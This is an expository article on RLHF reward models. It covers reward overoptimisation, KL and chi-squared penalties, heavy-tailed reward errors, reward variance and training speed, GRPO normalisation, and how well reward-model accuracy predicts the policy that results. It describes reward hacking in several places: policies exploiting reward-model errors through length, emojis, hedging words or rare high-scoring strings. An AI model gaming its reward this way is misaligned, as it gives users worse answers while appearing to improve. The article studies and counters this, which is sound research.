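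Coste and colleagues also tested a remedy. They scored each answer with all five reward models and used either the lowest score or the average minus a penalty for disagreement. An answer that exploits an error in only one model then gets a lower score than that model alone would give it. This removed overoptimisation under best-of-N, and also under PPO when combined with a small KL penalty of 0.01. With a single reward model, they needed a KL penalty of 0.2, which also limited how much the policy improved.

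Huang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics*, call overoptimisation a persistent challenge and list length, Markdown formatting and emojis among the patterns that policies exploit. They attribute much of the problem to keeping the reward model fixed while the policy changes. Their method feeds the policy's internal activations into the reward model and updates a small part of that model at every training step. They report that it raised win rates on AlpacaEval 2, a test of chat answers, by 5 to 8 percentage points compared with the same training using an ordinary reward model.

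### What accuracy would predict if errors were pure noise

How much reward should a developer expect to lose with a reward model of, say, 75% accuracy? Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, work this out for the simplest kind of error. They assume that the proxy reward $r$ is the gold reward $r^*$ plus random noise $z$:

$$r = r^* + z, \qquad r^* \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma_r^2), \qquad z \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2)$$

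The noise is independent of the gold reward, and both follow a normal distribution. Suppose optimisation produces answers with an average proxy score of $c$. Some of that is quality and some is luck, and a standard result for normal distributions gives the split:

$$\mathbb{E}[r^* \mid r = c] = \rho^2 c, \qquad \rho^2 = \frac{\sigma_r^2}{\sigma_r^2 + \sigma^2}$$

So $\rho^2$ is the share of the proxy gain that is real, and $\rho$ is the correlation between the proxy and gold rewards.

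Accuracy depends on the same $\rho$. The reward model orders two random answers to a prompt correctly if the proxy gap between them has the same sign as the gold gap. Wen and colleagues write the probability of a correct ordering as an integral, which they call too complex to solve analytically, so they solve it numerically. The integral has a closed form, but their paper doesn't give it.

Rescale both gaps to have a variance of 1. Call the gold gap $u$. The proxy gap is then $\rho u + \sqrt{1-\rho^2}\,v$, where $v$ is independent noise. Now plot $(u, v)$ as a point on a plane. It is equally likely to lie in any direction from the centre. The gold gap changes sign along one line through the centre, and the proxy gap changes sign along another, at an angle of $\arccos \rho$ to the first. The signs disagree only in the two wedges between these lines, which take up a fraction $\arccos(\rho)/\pi$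 of the circle. Therefore

$$\text{accuracy} = 1 - \frac{\arccos \rho}{\pi} = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{\arcsin \rho}{\pi}$$

The correlation $\rho$ is also the fraction of the possible improvement in gold reward that the policy gets when it is trained on the proxy. A given amount of optimisation raises whichever score it targets by some number of standard deviations, $k$. The gold reward therefore rises by $k$ of its own standard deviations if it is the target, but by only $\rho k$ if the proxy is.

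| Accuracy | Share of the proxy gain that is real ($\rho^2$) | Gold gain compared with training on the gold reward ($\rho$) |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.10 | 0.31 |
| 70% | 0.35 | 0.59 |
| 75% | 0.50 | 0.71 |
| 80% | 0.65 | 0.81 |
| 90% | 0.90 | 0.95 |

When the reward model is 75% accurate, only half of the proxy gain (the improvement measured by the reward model) is real, but the policy still gets 71% of the improvement it would have gotten from a perfect reward model. The missing 29% is the policy regret. Around this level, each extra percentage point of accuracy raises the real share of the proxy gain by about three points.

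Accuracy here means agreement with the gold reward, and one person's label is a noisy measure of that reward. The InstructGPT reward models matched their own labellers 72.4% of the time, which would give a real share of 0.42. But if a single label has the same chance, about 16%, of differing from the majority view on every pair, then the models agree with the majority about 83% of the time, and the real share is 0.75. The formula also assumes pairs of typical answers from the policy. A benchmark that pairs a strong model's answer with a weak one's is easier, so using its accuracy in the formula overestimates the real share.

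### Why real errors do more damage than noise

If errors were independent normal noise, part of any gain in proxy reward would be real, so more optimisation would always raise the gold reward. The gold reward of the best policy at each KL divergence would rise in a straight line with $d$. Gao and colleagues measured curves that bend down, so real errors must break the assumptions. They attribute the bend mainly to policies leaving the region that the training data covered. Wen and colleagues' own experiments also departed from the predicted curve, with different degrees of overoptimisation at similar accuracies.

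The assumption that the size of the errors is independent of the quality of the answer can fail. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) give an example in which the errors average zero at every level of quality. Gold rewards follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. The reward model scores very good and very bad answers perfectly, but it adds normal noise with a standard deviation of 2 to the scores of mediocre answers, those within one standard deviation of the average. About one answer in 3.5 million gets a proxy score of at least 5 by being excellent, while about one in 190 gets it by being mediocre with a lucky error, so nearly all the answers that score this high are mediocre. Kwa and colleagues say that the average gold reward of the selected answers tends to 0 as the threshold rises. The algebra seems to give 1 instead, because the better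 mediocre answers need slightly less luck, but in either case further optimisation eventually stops raising the gold reward.

The other assumption is that huge errors are extremely rare. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of a value above $t$ eventually falls more slowly than any exponential. Kwa and colleagues prove that if the initial policy's proxy rewards are heavy-tailed, some policies have an arbitrarily high average proxy reward and a KL divergence from the initial policy close to zero.

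For example, suppose an error larger than $t$ has probability $t^{-3}$. Errors above 1,000 then occur once in a billion answers. A policy that produces them once in 1,000 answers raises its average proxy reward by about 1 or more, at a KL divergence of about 0.013. A policy that produces errors above a million once in a million answers makes a similar gain at a divergence of about 0.00003. A KL penalty therefore does little to discourage such a policy. The gold reward doesn't improve, because almost all the policy's answers are the same as before.

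Kwa and colleagues prove that if errors are instead light-tailed and independent of quality, weakening the KL penalty raises the gold reward without limit, provided that the gold reward has no upper bound.

Kwa and colleagues also examined two open reward models, of 1.4 and 7 billion parameters, and found mostly light tails. On text written by a chat model, the larger one's scores looked roughly normal. They then searched for nonsense strings with extreme scores. A policy that used the highest-scoring of these 1% of the time would have a KL divergence of over 13 and gain less than 0.03 in average reward. The search covered only a small fraction of all possible strings, so it doesn't rule out strings with more extreme scores. Still, if tails are light, the decline that Gao and colleagues measured must have another cause. Kwa and colleagues think error and quality are dependent, so that whatever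 makes a reward model badly overrate an answer tends to make the answer worse too. They also acknowledge that OpenAI's reward models may have had heavier tails.

### When does a low average error guarantee a good policy?

Low error on the training distribution does not guarantee that a reward model will train a good language model. Fluri, Lang and colleagues make this point in the title of a 2024 paper that Wen and colleagues cite, *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions: Low Training Error Does Not Guarantee Low Regret*. A short calculation shows why low error is not enough and what a guarantee would require.

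Put the proxy and gold rewards on the same scale, and let $\varepsilon$ be the average size of the error over the initial policy's answers. Suppose optimisation can make no answer more than $C$ times as likely as it was under the initial policy. The average error under the new policy is then at most $C\varepsilon$. The proxy can overrate the policy it selects by that much, and underrate the best available policy by the same amount, so

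$$\text{policy regret} \le 2C\varepsilon$$

For best-of-N, $C$ is N, because an answer has only N chances to appear. In the flattery example the average error is 0.005, so best-of-16 can lose at most 0.16 points.

PPO has no such cap. If the initial policy gives each word of a 100-word answer a probability of one half, the whole answer has a probability of about $10^{-30}$, and PPO could in principle make it nearly certain. The bound is useless unless $\varepsilon$ is far below $10^{-30}$, which no test set could establish. A low average error guarantees low regret, but only if it is low compared with the initial probability of the rarest answer the policy could learn to give.

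A KL penalty can fail to stop a policy from exploiting a rare error in the reward model. Suppose the reward model overrates one answer in a million by 7 points and is otherwise perfect. Its average error is 0.000007, but with a penalty strength of 0.5, the best policy under the penalised objective gives such answers more than half the time. To protect against an error that occurs with probability $p$, the penalty strength has to exceed the size of the error divided by roughly $\log(1/p)$. A developer who hasn't found the error doesn't know its size or its probability.

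*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) starts from a weaker requirement than low error. It calls a reward a reasonable proxy if it correlates with the true reward on the behaviour of some base policy, which in RLHF is the initial policy. The two rewards may differ by any amount in situations that policy rarely reaches. In one example, a traffic simulator, a few self-driving cars help to regulate the flow. Average speed is a good proxy for short commutes when cars drive as people normally do, but training a policy to maximise speed made commutes worse than under the base policy.

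They prove that a penalty can still guarantee an improvement in the true reward, and that it can be weaker when the correlation is stronger. Their penalty uses the chi-squared ($\chi^2$) divergence instead of KL:

$$\chi^2(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_{\text{ref}}}\left[\left(\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)} - 1\right)^2\right]$$

The Cauchy-Schwarz inequality shows why this quantity is useful. If $\sigma_e$ is the standard deviation of the error under the initial policy, then

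$$\text{gold gain} \;\ge\; \text{proxy gain} - \sigma_e \sqrt{\chi^2(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})}$$

The $\chi^2$ divergence grows much faster than the KL divergence when a policy shifts toward answers that used to be rare. If answers that used to appear once in 1,000 now make up 96% of the policy's output, the KL divergence is 6.5 and the $\chi^2$ divergence is about 920. If those answers used to appear once in a million, the KL divergence only doubles, to 13, while the $\chi^2$ divergence rises to about 920,000. The bound also covers heavy-tailed errors with finite variance, for which the KL penalty fails.

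Laidlaw and colleagues tested the idea on traffic control, pandemic policy, blood glucose regulation and RLHF. They report that their version, which compares the situations policies reach as well as the actions they take, gave better true reward than the usual penalty in all four. But a penalty on rare answers applies to good ones as well as bad ones. If the initial policy writes a brilliant answer once in a million tries, a $\chi^2$ penalty penalizes learning to write it every time as heavily as learning an exploit of the same rarity.

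## Can a reward model rank every answer correctly and still train slowly?

A reward model can rank every answer correctly and still train a policy very slowly if it gives nearly equal scores to the answers the policy usually writes. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) prove this for a simplified policy in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* and report experiments that agree with it. Unlike overoptimisation, which comes from errors in the reward model and gets worse as training goes on, slow training can happen without them and matters most when the run is short.

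### Why small score gaps slow training down

PPO is a policy-gradient method. Methods of this kind estimate which small change to the policy's weights would raise the average score fastest, and then make that change. For one prompt $x$, the direction of the change is

$$\nabla_\theta\, \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}[r(x,y)] = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\big[(r(x,y) - \bar r(x))\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\big]$$

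where $\theta$ stands for the weights and $\bar r(x)$ is the average score of the policy's answers. An answer that scores above average pulls the weights in the direction that makes it more likely, and one that scores below average pushes them the other way. The strength of each pull depends on the distance from the average. If all the likely answers score close to the average, the pulls are weak and the weights hardly move.

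Reward variance measures how widely the scores spread over the answers that a given policy is likely to produce:

$$\mathrm{Var}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}[r(x,y)] = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\big[(r(x,y) - \bar r(x))^2\big] = \tfrac{1}{2}\, \mathbb{E}_{y,y' \sim \pi_\theta}\big[(r(x,y) - r(x,y'))^2\big]$$

The last expression is half the average squared gap between two answers drawn from the policy. Accuracy depends only on the sign of each gap, while reward variance depends on its size. Suppose a policy writes two answers equally often. If they score 2.0 and 0.9, the variance is 0.30, and if they score 2.0 and 1.9, it is 0.0025. By the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality, the gradient's length is at most the square root of the variance times a factor that doesn't involve the rewards, so this limit is 11 times lower in the second case.

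Reward variance also depends on the policy. An answer with an extreme score adds almost nothing to the variance if the policy almost never generates that answer.

### A worked example

Suppose a prompt has only three possible answers, and two reward models score them as follows.

| Answer | Initial probability | Gold reward | Model 1 | Model 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.495 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 0.495 | 0.5 | 0.01 | 1 |
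| C | 0.01 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |

Model 1 orders all three pairs correctly and has a reward variance of 0.0098. Model 2 puts B above C, so it gets one of the three pairs wrong, but its reward variance is 0.2475.

Let the policy be a tabular softmax policy, which has a separate adjustable number $\theta_y$ for each answer and writes answer $y$ with a probability proportional to $e^{\theta_y}$. Without a KL penalty, policy-gradient training changes each number at the rate $\pi(y)(r(y) - \bar r)$. The average gold reward therefore rises at the rate

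$$\sum_y \pi(y)^2\, \big(r(y) - \bar r\big)\big(r^*(y) - \bar r^*\big)$$

At the start, this is 0.00072 under model 1 and 0.0613 under model 2, about 85 times faster. Model 1 scores C far above the average, but the policy writes C only 1% of the time, and squaring that probability makes C's contribution tiny. Nearly all the remaining answers are A or B, and model 1 scores them only 0.01 apart.

Solving the equations forward in time shows that after 7 units of training time, model 2 has raised the average gold reward from 0.26 to 0.45, while under model 1 it is still 0.26. But model 2 trains the policy to write B every time, so the gold reward levels off at 0.5. Under model 1, training speeds up as C becomes more common. The gold reward passes 0.5 after about 70 units, reaches about 0.9 after 80, and approaches 1. Model 2 is therefore better if the developer has to stop training at 20 units,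 but model 1 is better if training can run for 100.

Razin and colleagues prove that for best-of-N, a perfectly accurate reward model such as model 1 is at least as good as any other reward model at every N, because best-of-N depends only on the order of the scores.

Model 2 orders two of the three pairs correctly, and its only mistake involves C, which the policy rarely produces. Among pairs of different answers drawn from the policy, it orders 98% correctly. Measuring accuracy on the policy's own answers would therefore show that model 2 is nearly as accurate as model 1, but not that training starts 85 times faster with model 2.

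### What the theorems prove

Razin and colleagues' most general result concerns the time $t_\gamma$ that training takes to raise the average reward on a prompt by some fixed amount $\gamma$. With $S$ as the set of training prompts and $\pi_0$ as the initial policy,

$$t_\gamma \;\ge\; c \cdot \Big(\mathbb{E}_{x \in S}\big[\mathrm{Var}_{y \sim \pi_0}[r(x,y)]\big]\Big)^{-1/3}$$

The bound applies to gains in the gold reward as well as the proxy, with or without a KL penalty. Dividing the variance by 1,000 raises the minimum time tenfold. Razin and colleagues show that low variance makes both the initial gradient and the higher derivatives small. The proof needs both, because a gradient that starts weak could otherwise grow quickly and move the policy out of the flat region where it started.

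This theorem applies to any language model that turns its outputs into next-word probabilities in the usual way. It guarantees that low variance means slow training, but not that high variance means fast training. It also can't be used to predict how long a real run will take. The constant $c$ includes a division by $8L^2$, where $L$ is the maximum answer length. At the 512 tokens (words or parts of words) used in the experiments, $8L^2$ is over two million. The constant also depends on how sensitive the policy's outputs are to changes in its weights, and in theory that sensitivity could grow during training and offset the low variance.

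The minimum can be far below the actual time even for tabular policies, where a tighter version of the bound uses the power −1/2. In the three-answer example, the bound gives a minimum of 1 unit of time to raise the gold reward by 0.1 under model 1. The actual time is about 65 units, compared with about 2 under model 2.

The other two theorems assume a tabular policy. One is that for any initial policy there is a perfectly accurate reward model that takes arbitrarily long to raise the gold reward, and an almost wholly inaccurate one that doesn't. The accurate model's scores all fall in a tiny range. The inaccurate model gives a high score to one good answer and low scores, in the wrong order, to everything else. With $n$ possible answers, it orders at most $2/n$ of the pairs correctly.

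Training time with the inaccurate model is inversely proportional to the initial probability of the good answer, so training is fast only if the policy already writes that answer fairly often. A more general version of the theorem covers almost any two levels of accuracy. Fast and slow reward models exist at nearly every level, so the theorem doesn't imply that accuracy itself slows training.

The remaining theorem is that the best reward model can depend on the initial policy. Its proof uses two reward models, each of which gives a score of 1 to a different good answer and −1 to all others. A policy that often produces one of these good answers and almost never produces the other improves quickly with the reward model that gives its frequent answer a 1, and arbitrarily slowly with the other reward model. The result is reversed for a policy that often produces the second answer and almost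 never the first. Both policies start with the same average gold reward, so the difference in speed doesn't come from one of them starting out better.

All three theorems assume infinitely small training steps and exact gradients, which require averaging over every possible answer. Real training estimates the gradient from a few sampled answers, and a language model, unlike a tabular policy, shares its weights between answers. Razin and colleagues therefore tested whether the same pattern appears in ordinary training.

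### Six reward models for one policy

The main experiment used Pythia-2.8B, a small open language model, as the policy. Razin and colleagues first trained it to imitate answers from the AlpacaFarm dataset. For the later stages, they took prompts from UltraFeedback, a standard preference dataset, using about 33,000 to train reward models and about 8,300 to train the policy. They used ArmoRM, a reward model that once led RewardBench, as the gold reward and relabelled the UltraFeedback pairs with it.

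They trained five reward models on preference pairs from different sources. One used only pairs of answers written by the initial policy, one used only UltraFeedback's answers, which other models had written, and three used mixtures. They made a sixth by multiplying the gold reward's scores by 0.001 on half the prompts. This model ranks every pair correctly, but its scores for answers to those prompts barely differ.

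To compare reward models fairly, they put all the scores on a common scale. For each of 500 prompts, they sampled 10 answers from the initial policy. They then adjusted each reward model's 5,000 scores by subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation. This gives each model's scores a total variance of 1, and the model's reward variance is roughly the share that comes from differences between answers to the same prompt. The rest comes from differences between prompts' average scores, which don't help the policy choose between answers.

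On this scale, reward variance fell from 0.63 for the model trained only on the policy's own answers to 0.31 for the one trained only on UltraFeedback's answers. It was 0.26 for the gold reward and 0.11 for the sixth model.

They trained the policy with RLOO, a policy-gradient method that needs less computation than PPO. For each prompt, RLOO samples several answers, here two, and compares each answer's score with the average score of the others. They trained three times with each reward model, making three passes over the prompts each time, with a KL penalty of 0.05.

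The sixth model raised the gold reward much more slowly than less accurate models did. Early in training, training on one of the proxies even raised the gold reward faster than training on the gold reward itself. The gap was larger in another experiment with a 1-billion-parameter Pythia, where reward variance was 0.69 to 0.76 for the trained proxies and 0.32 for the gold reward. With longer training, the gold reward levelled off sooner under the proxies and sometimes fell. Policies trained with accurate reward models also reached a given gold reward at a lower KL divergence from the initial policy.

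The proxy's early lead over the gold reward may depend partly on how the rewards are scaled. ArmoRM's scores vary more between prompts than between answers to the same prompt, so dividing by the overall standard deviation shrinks the differences between answers that matter for training.

Razin and colleagues then calculated how well different measurements predicted the gains after half a pass over the prompts. They repeated the analysis in four variants of the experiment, each with six reward models. The table gives the correlations; the last column uses the average of reward variance and accuracy.

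| Experiment | Variance with proxy gain | Variance with gold gain | Accuracy on the policy's answers with gold gain | Variance and accuracy with gold gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-2.8B | 0.98 | 0.83 | −0.28 | 0.94 |
| Pythia-1B | 0.94 | 0.41 | 0.29 | 0.89 |
| Pythia-1B, first trained on UltraFeedback answers | 0.66 | 0.26 | 0.05 | 0.29 |
| Pythia-1B, different gold reward | 0.89 | 0.39 | 0.26 | 0.73 |
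| Pythia-1B, different score scaling | 0.94 | 0.28 | 0.42 | 0.81 |

Reward variance predicts the proxy gain well, but part of that relationship is automatic, because the same change in the policy raises the score more when a reward model's scores are widely spaced. The gold gain matters more, and variance alone predicts it well only in the first experiment. With six reward models, a correlation has to exceed about 0.81 to be significant at the 5% level. The combined measure does better in every row, but only slightly in the third, where the trained reward models had similar variances.

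For the last row, the team divided each reward model's scores by the square root of its average reward variance. This gave all six models the same average variance, so the theorem's lower bound no longer distinguishes them. The remaining pattern must have another cause, such as how the variance is distributed over prompts. The sixth model, for example, still gives almost no signal on half of them.

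The Pythia-2.8B experiment also can't cleanly separate variance from accuracy among the five trained reward models, because reward variance ranks them in the same order as accuracy on the policy's own answers. That accuracy falls from 66% for the first model in the ranking to 59% for the last. Only the artificial sixth model combines high accuracy with low variance. That model shows that an accurate reward model can still have a serious problem, but not how often ordinary reward models do. It also explains the negative correlation for accuracy in the first row, which Razin and colleagues say isn't typical.

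### Different policies with public reward models

In further experiments, Razin and colleagues used each of four public reward models, with RewardBench scores from 65.4 to 90.9, to train six policies for one pass over the prompts. The table shows the average gain in gold reward, with each reward model's RewardBench score in brackets. Policies marked "Instruct" had already been through Meta's instruction training.

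| Initial policy | RM-Gemma-2B (65.4) | RM-Tulu-V2-8B (74.5) | GRM-Gemma-2-2B (88.4) | GRM-Llama-3.2-3B (90.9) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-1B | 0.108 | 0.173 | 0.176 | 0.148 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.274 | 0.320 | 0.280 | 0.278 |
| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | 0.101 | 0.097 | 0.105 | 0.124 |
| Pythia-2.8B | 0.094 | 0.131 | 0.140 | 0.167 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.243 | 0.248 | 0.248 | 0.272 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 0.094 | 0.091 | 0.096 | 0.099 |

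A different reward model came first for each of the three smallest policies, though the lead on Pythia-1B was well within the variation between runs. On Llama-3.2-1B, a reward model with a RewardBench score of 74.5 clearly beat both models that scored around 90. The reward model with the highest RewardBench score came first for all three larger policies, although the difference in the last row is too small to determine a winner. The evidence that different policies need different reward models therefore comes mainly from 1-billion-parameter policies.

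RM-Gemma-2B had the highest reward variance for all six policies, meaning its scores separated their answers most widely. It produced the largest proxy gains but never the largest gold gain. It was also the least accurate in ranking the policies' own answers, at 64 to 68%.

### Does rescaling the rewards remove the problem?

Scaling up the scores may not fix slow training caused by low variance, even though multiplying every score by 10 multiplies the variance by 100. Razin and colleagues tried such scaling in preliminary experiments and found that it didn't change the trends. They point out that it would also amplify the noise in gradients estimated from samples.

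The Adam optimiser probably contributes to this result. It divides each update by the typical size of recent gradients, so multiplying all the scores by a constant changes little except their weight relative to the KL penalty. This makes low variance fairly easy to compensate for when it occurs on every prompt, but harder when it occurs on only some, because the high-variance prompts dominate each update.

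Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a widely used alternative to PPO, deals with this directly. It samples a group of answers to each prompt and replaces each score $r_i$ with

$$\hat A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1, \ldots, r_n)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1, \ldots, r_n)}$$

In the three-answer example, 92% of groups of eight answers from the initial policy don't contain C. In those groups, the scores of 0 and 0.01 under model 1 give the same values of $\hat A_i$ as the scores of 0 and 1 under model 2. When C appears once, its $\hat A_i$ under model 1 is about 2.6, and every other answer's is about −0.4. Training with model 1 should therefore lose its 85-fold disadvantage and start about as fast as with model 2, while still favouring the best answer.

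*When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026) notes that with only two answers per prompt, GRPO's division removes the size of the gap between their rewards and keeps only its sign. Razin and colleagues repeated the public reward-model experiment with GRPO on the three smallest policies. GRM-Gemma-2-2B came first on Pythia-1B and GRM-Llama-3.2-3B on Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, while all four reward models were about equal on Llama-3.2-1B. If these runs used two answers per prompt, as the RLOO runs did, gap size can't explain the differences. The team didn't use GRPO with the sixth, artificially flattened reward model, which would have tested their argument more directly.

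Reward variance can still matter under GRPO. If every answer in a group gets the same reward, GRPO has no useful signal to rescale, as *Save Your Saturated Data* (2026) shows for groups where every answer is correct. Identical rewards are common when a checker gives only 0 or 1. Small gaps are also more likely to reflect quirks of the reward model than differences in quality, and GRPO gives them as much weight as large gaps. *RAGEN-2* (2026) derives a lower limit on the noise in GRPO's updates that is inversely proportional to the reward variance, other things being equal.

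The benefit of rescaling also seems to depend on model size. Ge (2026), in *Why GRPO Needs Normalization*, compared dividing by each prompt's own standard deviation, dividing by a single value for all prompts, and not dividing at all. Per-prompt division worked best on a 1.5-billion-parameter model, with gains appearing midway through training, when variances had begun to differ between prompts. On a 7-billion-parameter model, the three options were statistically indistinguishable. Some versions of GRPO omit the division, so the size of the gaps matters again for them. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) argues that three popular algorithms differ mainly in how they treat this standard deviation.

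*MMR1* (2025) tries to improve training by favouring prompts with high reward variance. It supports this choice with a theorem that complements Razin and colleagues' result. The theorem gives a minimum expected improvement that grows in proportion to a prompt's reward variance.

In *Accelerating RLHF Training with Reward Variance Increase*, Yang, Gu and colleagues (2025) replace the scores within each group of answers with new ones that have the largest possible variance, without changing the average or reversing any ranking. For example, if four equally likely answers score 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 1, the new scores are 0, 0, 0 and 1. In tests with a Pythia policy and two public reward models, this raised the gold reward faster than ordinary GRPO over one pass through the prompts. But GRPO divides by the group's standard deviation afterwards, so higher variance alone can't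 explain the gain. The method also turns many small differences into ties and concentrates the reward on the top answers, which may help.

### Variance between equally good answers

A wide spread of scores is useful only if it reflects real differences in quality. For a small amount of optimisation, this follows from the formula given earlier for the best policy under a KL penalty. When the penalty strength $\beta$ is large, the gain in gold reward on a prompt is approximately

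$$\frac{1}{\beta}\,\mathrm{Cov}(r, r^*) = \frac{1}{\beta}\,\rho\,\sigma_r\,\sigma_{r^*}$$

where $\sigma_r$ and $\sigma_{r^*}$ are the standard deviations of the proxy and gold rewards over the initial policy's answers, and $\rho$ is their correlation. Adding random score differences that have nothing to do with quality raises $\sigma_r$ but lowers $\rho$ by the same factor. The gold gain stays the same, while the policy moves further from its starting point.

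Viswanathan, Wang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Discretizing Reward Models* that variance in reward helps training when answers differ in quality but harms it when they are equally good. In one of their examples, the task is to name a winner at Wimbledon in 2019. A popular reward model from Skywork gave −1.3 to Novak Djokovic, who won the men's singles, and −19.3 to Robert Farah, who won the men's doubles. It gave a higher score than Farah's to Jack Sock, a wrong answer, at −18.8.

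To remedy this, they merge scores that probably don't differ meaningfully. They estimate each score's uncertainty by running the reward model four times on each answer, with a random 2% of its internal values switched off each time. They then group answers with similar scores and replace each score with its group's rank. This adds about 15% to the training time.

In a controlled test, Viswanathan and colleagues trained a reward model on pairs of answers. In 80% of the pairs, only the preferred answer followed the prompt's instructions correctly. In the other 20%, the preferred answer merely used more hedging words such as "possibly". A Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct policy trained on the raw scores with GRPO got better at following instructions at first, then got worse as it hedged increasingly. With merged scores, it hedged less and kept most of its ability. GRPO's rescaling evidently didn't prevent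 the policy from exploiting differences unrelated to correctness.

They also trained the same policy with four public reward models, two strengths of KL penalty and three random seeds, and measured performance on two mathematics tests and one instruction-following test. Merged scores beat raw scores by more than one standard deviation in 10 of 24 comparisons, and they report no significant losses in the others. On MATH, a set of competition problems, the untrained policy scored 47.2%. Training with ArmoRM and the stronger penalty lowered the average to 20.8% with raw scores and 45.1% with merged scores. But with one of the Skywork models, merging lowered the average from 51.6% to 33.4%, because one of the three runs collapsed. With so few runs, even that drop could not reach statistical significance.

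## How well does accuracy predict the result when another reward model plays the human judge?

Accuracy predicts the result fairly well when reward models differ only in how many of their training labels are wrong. When they come from different developers, accuracy may predict the result well, not at all or in the wrong direction, depending on the test prompts and which model acts as the judge.

The evidence on wrong labels comes from Wen and colleagues, who released their paper in October 2024 and presented it at ICLR 2025. Like Gao and colleagues, they replaced human judgement with a reward model, but they used ten gold rewards instead of one.

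### Ninety pairs from ten reward models

The team trained ten reward models on the same set of about 112,000 preference pairs from eight public datasets, starting each from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, an open chat model. For each reward model, they flipped a different share of the labels at random. The flips overlapped, so training sets with 5% and 15% of their labels flipped would have different labels for 10% of the pairs.

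Each of the ten models then served as the gold reward, with the other nine as proxies, giving 90 gold-proxy pairs. Accuracy here is the share of test pairs that the proxy orders the same way as the gold model. The main experiment took its test pairs from RewardBench but did not use its labels.

This design saves a lot of computing because it needs only ten policies for each optimisation method. For example, the policy trained on model 3 is the proxy-trained policy in nine pairs and the standard of comparison in the nine pairs where model 3 is gold. The initial policy was also Llama-3-8B-Instruct. For best-of-N, the team used 1,280 answers to each of RewardBench's 2,733 distinct prompts, which required about 35 million scores. They ran PPO without a KL penalty.

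They measured the outcome with the normalised drop ratio (NDR):

$$\text{NDR} = \frac{J_{r^*}(\pi) - J_{r^*}(\pi_0)}{J_{r^*}(\pi^*) - J_{r^*}(\pi_0)}$$

Here $J_{r^*}$ is a policy's average gold reward, $\pi_0$ is the initial policy, $\pi$ is the policy optimised on the proxy, and $\pi^*$ is the policy optimised on the gold reward with the same settings. Suppose the initial policy has an average gold reward of 2.0, which rises to 5.0 after training on the gold model or to 4.1 after training on a proxy. The ratio is 2.1/3.0, or 0.7, so training on the proxy achieved 70% of the gain from training on the gold model. A negative ratio means that training on the proxy made the policy worse.

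A higher ratio is therefore better, although the paper calls it "policy regret", which normally means a loss. When Wen and colleagues report that accuracy is positively related to policy regret, they mean that more accurate reward models kept more of the gold reward. Regret in the usual sense, as a share of the available gain, is 1 − NDR. If errors were pure normal noise, the NDR would equal the correlation $\rho$ from the earlier derivation.

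### Correlations of 0.75 and 0.61

| | Spearman | Kendall | Pearson | Mean reciprocal rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-N | 0.75 | 0.66 | 0.75 | 0.63 |
| PPO | 0.61 | 0.47 | 0.64 | 0.52 |

The Spearman correlation compares the ranking by accuracy with the ranking by NDR. A Kendall correlation of 0.66 means that the more accurate of two reward models gives the better result about 83% of the time. Under PPO, this falls to about 73%.

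The mean reciprocal rank measures how well a developer would do by picking the most accurate proxy. It is 1 if that proxy always gives the best policy and 0.5 if it always gives the second best. Picking one of nine proxies at random would average 0.31.

Proxy reward models with similar accuracy often gave quite different results. When the gold model was trained on unflipped labels, the gold reward barely fell with any proxy as N increased in best-of-N selection. When 15% of the gold model's training labels were flipped, the gold reward eventually fell with nearly every proxy, including some that were about as accurate as proxies in the unflipped case.

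Accuracy can't capture this difference, because two models agree equally often whichever of them is gold, while the NDR depends on which one is gold. In half of the 90 pairs, the gold model learned from noisier labels than the proxy did. A policy can then lose gold reward by failing to reproduce the gold model's mistakes, and a human judge wouldn't count that as a loss.

The 90 pairs also provide much less information than 90 separate experiments would, because each policy appears in 18 of them. If the pairs were independent, the 95% interval for the PPO correlation of 0.61 would run from about 0.46 to 0.73; with only ten independent data points, it would run from about 0 to 0.9. The true uncertainty is presumably in between. The paper's error ranges for other results cover only the choice of test answers, not chance differences between PPO runs.

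An appendix gives some idea of how large those differences might be. Wen and colleagues tried several KL penalties with the same ten reward models, and with a penalty of zero they got a Spearman correlation of 0.48 instead of 0.61. They don't explain the discrepancy, which is about as large as the gap between PPO and best-of-N.

In that appendix, accuracy predicted the overall ranking of reward models better with a small penalty. The correlation rose to 0.67 with a penalty of 0.05 and was 0.63 with a penalty of 0.1. But accuracy became worse at identifying the best reward model. The mean reciprocal rank fell from 0.52 without a penalty to 0.38 with a penalty of 0.1, not far above chance. With a penalty of 0.5, training sometimes collapsed.

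### Which test sets predict best?

Wen and colleagues also changed the test set to see which version predicted the NDR best. Testing a reward model on answers from the policy it will train didn't consistently improve the prediction. For best-of-N, the policy's answers gave a correlation of 0.64, compared with 0.68 to 0.70 for answers from three other language models. For PPO, the policy's answers did best, with 0.65 compared with 0.53 to 0.60. Each figure varies by about 0.04 between samples of answers. RewardBench's original answers, a mixture from many models, gave the 0.75 and 0.61 in the main results.

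The quality of the answers mattered more. The team ranked many answers to each prompt by gold reward and built test pairs from different parts of the ranking. The most predictive pairs matched a middling answer with a poor one for best-of-N, and a very good answer with a middling one for PPO. The team attributes this to PPO moving the policy further, which makes it more important that the proxy can rank very good answers.

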